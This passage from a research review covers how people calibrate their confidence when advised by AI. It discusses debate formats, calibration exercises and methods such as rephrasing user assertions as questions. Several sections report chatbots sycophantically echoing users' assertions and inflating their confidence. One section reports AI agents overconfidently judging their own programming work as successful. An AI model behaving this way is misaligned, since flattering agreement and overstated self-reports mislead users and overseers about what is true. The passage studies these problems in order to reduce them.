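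People may also give up correct answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions, a single GPT-4o "consultant" then argued for one side, which was correct half the time. In the 223 sessions where it argued against the person's first answer, people corrected 62 of 83 wrong answers but abandoned 71 of 140 right ones, so their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

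The consultant changed people's minds more often when it was right (75% of the time) than when it was wrong (51%), but people started with more right answers than wrong ones. If these rates held for everyone, constant objections would improve accuracy only for people who start out right less than about 60% of the time. Someone who started out right 80% of the time would end up right about 54% of the time.

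### Three exercises for judging one's own confidence

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether exercises could improve people's calibration, first without an AI and then with one. Participants predicted from short profiles whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, as in *As Confidence Aligns*, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

The experiment without an AI had 241 participants. Everyone made 10 predictions to get used to the task and later made the 20 that counted. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three exercises or to a control group that did none:

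- **Think:** Before rating their confidence, participants said which details might favour the other answer and what the most likely reason would be if they were wrong.
- **Bet:** Participants could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction. They started with 200 coins, worth $1 in total.
- **Feedback:** Participants made 20 extra predictions beforehand. After each one, they learned the right answer and whether their confidence had been too high, too low or about right. They then saw a summary comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

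The Think, Bet and Feedback exercises all made people's predictions more accurate than the control group's. Think and Feedback also significantly reduced calibration error, but Bet did not. Ma and colleagues suggest that losing coins may not have mattered enough to people, which is plausible because the largest possible bet was worth 5 cents.

The control group was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the Think and Feedback groups rated theirs. Asking users whether they feel well calibrated is therefore a poor way to evaluate such methods.

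Some of the improvement in calibration may have come from better predictions rather than from better judgment of them. If someone stays 80% confident while their accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, their calibration improves even though their confidence hasn't changed. The Feedback group had also practised on 20 extra cases with the answers provided, which could have taught them to predict incomes better as well as to judge their own accuracy. This explanation fits the Think group less well, since they got no answers.

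Each exercise has drawbacks. People found Think more complex and mentally demanding than the other versions. Feedback didn't make the task less pleasant, but it took extra time and requires a set of questions with known answers, which a user deciding whether to change jobs doesn't have.

### The exercises with an AI adviser

In an earlier experiment with 94 people, Ma and colleagues found that those with worse calibration also used an AI's advice less well. They therefore tested Feedback with an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. Of 117 participants, 57 did the Feedback exercise and 60 did not. Everyone made a prediction, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision.

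Feedback again reduced calibration error, and it raised accuracy before and after people saw the AI's advice. People who did the exercise were right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, a higher rate than the AI's.

People who had done the exercise made fewer wrong final decisions when the AI was right, but not significantly fewer when it was wrong. The improvement when the AI was right could simply reflect their better initial predictions. The exercise made no significant difference on a stricter measure, accuracy in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

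People who had done the exercise were more likely to side with whoever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This is sensible when both are well calibrated, and it helped when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. But they made more errors than the other group when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. Training users to calibrate themselves could therefore make them more vulnerable to a chatbot that always sounds sure.

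The AI was a simple statistical model that had no access to the participants' answers, and Ma and colleagues measured calibration before they saw its advice. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the exercise would stop an agreeable chatbot from inflating people's confidence afterwards.

### Hiding the user's view from the AI

Later research on language models has mostly tested whether a method changes the model's replies, and much less often whether it brings users' confidence closer to their accuracy. The debugging experiment by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues is a partial exception, because their less sycophantic chatbot weakened students' wrong beliefs but not their correct ones.

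Users can try to keep a chatbot from echoing their views by not revealing them. Dubois and colleagues tested this with several wordings of each of 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question, but their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher when the user asserted something.

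Dubois and colleagues then tried to reduce sycophancy towards assertions. They estimated its level on a statistical scale where lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

| What happened to the user's assertion | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The model answered it as it stood | 1.13 |
| The model had instructions not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
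| A separate model turned it into a question first | −0.55 |

The last method, which gave the answering model only the question, worked best, as one would expect if the assertion itself leads the model to agree. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less.

Telling a model not to be sycophantic is less reliable. It helped in these tests, but *SWAY* (2026), which covered six models and three sets of prompts, found that such an instruction can increase sycophancy. Having the model consider the opposite assumption brought sycophancy close to zero. However, a model that ignored everything the user wrote would also get a low score, so a low score doesn't prove that an answer is good.

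Neither study measured users' confidence, but the formula for agreement shows why hiding their view from the AI could help. In the earlier example, a user who mistook an echoing AI's agreement for an independent opinion was about 17 points too confident. If the AI can't see the user's view, that gap closes without the user becoming less confident, because the AI's agreement is then as strong evidence as the user assumed.

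An assistant could also record its verdict before it sees the user's opinion, then show the user both that verdict and any later revision. The user could then see whether the AI agreed from the start or changed its answer after seeing their opinion. No experiment has tested whether this improves users' calibration.

Some people already avoid revealing what they want to hear. One user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) had stopped asking whether bananas are an allergen and asked for the food's benefits and drawbacks instead. This may produce a more balanced reply, but the reply could discuss potassium and sugar without mentioning allergies, which wouldn't help someone with a rash. The user also left out personal context, which an adviser may need. It is safer to leave out the opinion ("I think it's the bananas") but include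 the facts (the rash, and what the person ate that day).

### Asking for the case against

Neutral wording may not be enough if a chatbot tends to choose examples that fit the most obvious idea. Users can also ask for evidence against their view. The business owner who favours television commercials could ask for television campaigns that failed and magazine campaigns that succeeded. Another user in the same study asks the chatbot, "What am I overlooking?" Users reported these habits, but the study did not test whether they work.

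The best evidence on users comes from the other half of the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated a COVID-19 claim over three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. The user could question either copy. Another 448 sessions used the single consultant.

| | Debate | Single consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
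| Accuracy after | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Brier score after | 0.231 | 0.335 |

After hearing only the consultant, people had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 they would have got by giving 50% confidence every time. After a debate, their score was slightly better than 0.25. The Brier score doesn't show how much of the difference came from calibration and how much from discrimination.

Debate still left people overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure. Among participants with mainstream views on COVID-19 who were wrong both beforehand and afterward, confidence rose by 9.9% after a debate, which included the case against their mistaken view, compared with 20.0% after the consultant.

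The comparison probably overstates the benefit of debate, because an ordinary assistant is right more often than a consultant that argues for the wrong side half the time. Debate also gives both sides equal space even when the evidence strongly favors one, which could make people less sure of an obvious truth than they should be. Debate is also slow, at about 11 minutes per claim across both formats.

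Searching for faults can improve an AI's own calibration too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI agents estimated whether a piece of programming work had succeeded. Telling them to look for bugs first reduced calibration error from 42 to 30 points for a GPT model and from 37 to 24 for a Claude model. Claude also became better at telling successes from failures (0.64 compared with 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing). GPT did not, so its estimates mostly became more cautious for successes and failures alike. The search more than doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

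Asking for counterexamples may also be too narrow. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, more people found the rule when they saw random sequences than when they saw sequences chosen to contradict their guesses. The business owner might therefore learn more by listing similar firms without regard to how they advertised, then checking how each one fared. A chatbot working from memory can't draw a truly random sample, so a public database would be a better source.

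People can dislike criticism even when it is useful. Naveed and Fain found that people rated their candid assistant lower for respect and satisfaction. Users who dislike an assistant's objections may switch to a more agreeable one.

### Wording that matches the model's uncertainty

Fluent explanations would mislead people less if chatbots expressed certainty only when their answers were likely to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Chatbots could adjust their wording automatically, but only if developers can estimate that confidence accurately.

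Asking a model how sure it is doesn't reliably show how likely its answer is to be right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six models whose weights are public and found that they were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. The researchers used this bias by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking how likely it was to be right. This improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining the model.

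Subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence estimate a model gives would not help. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. A blanket reduction would worsen the underconfidence on easy tests, as it would for people. Developers can instead train models to report their uncertainty more accurately. One method, described in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), rewards a model for conveying its uncertainty accurately to a listener.

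Showing users an AI's accurate confidence figures may not bring their own confidence into line with their accuracy. In an experiment with 94 people, Ma and colleagues showed half of them the AI's well-calibrated confidence. This did not significantly improve their calibration or accuracy. They followed the AI's wrong advice less often but also rejected more of its correct advice.

Showing users a language model's confidence may widen the gap between their own confidence and their accuracy. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,364 participants became more confident after seeing a model's answer, especially when they also saw how confident the model was. Experiments on wording have not yet isolated the effect of a chatbot agreeing with a user's mistake in tentative words, such as "I lean towards your answer, but only slightly".

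### Explaining the point back

A chatbot could counter an illusion of understanding by asking users to explain a point in their own words before it moves on. Eleftheriou and colleagues tested four chatbots, and the one that did this produced the closest match between felt and graded understanding, with a gap of about 4 percentage points compared with 28 for the standard chatbot. But the differences in grades could be due to chance, and explaining took more mental effort. Another chatbot, which gave hints, produced the largest learning gains without a matching rise in frustration.

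The extra effort also takes time from other practice. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), calculus students who explained their reasoning and got feedback from a language model wrote better explanations for new kinds of problem. But they did not learn more overall in the same 60 minutes than students who practised without writing such explanations.

A small course experiment suggests that rules for using a chatbot might help students judge what they know. *Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) compared engineering students in Tehran who practised probability problems without a language model, with unrestricted use of one, or with rules for its use. The rules told students to ask for reasoning and hints before answers, test themselves and check the model's output. All the students then took quizzes without help.

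On the fourth topic, students without a model rated their understanding 17.4 points above their quiz score, on a scale from 0 to 100. Students who used a model without restrictions rated it 14.4 points below their score, and those who used one under rules rated it 1.0 point below. Judging the methods by how much they lowered confidence would favor unrestricted use, even though it replaced overconfidence with underconfidence.

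The study can't establish that the rules caused the closer match. It analysed only 37 students, and the researchers moved four of them between the two chatbot groups based on how they had actually used the model. More careful students may have been more likely both to follow the rules and to judge themselves accurately. The comparison also treats a rating of 7 out of 10 as a score of 70%, which is only a rough equivalence.

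It is also unclear which rule would have helped. Students in the guided group nearly always asked for reasoning, but they practised actively in only 26% of the coded sessions and checked the model's claims in 41%. They also averaged 17 messages per session, compared with 11 in the unrestricted group.

Asking people to explain an answer back could make them underconfident. The loss of confidence in Meyers and colleagues' study extended to unrelated subjects, presumably including some that people understood well. A chatbot that asks for an explanation should therefore also tell users what they got right, because one that only pointed out gaps would resemble the AI that always objects.
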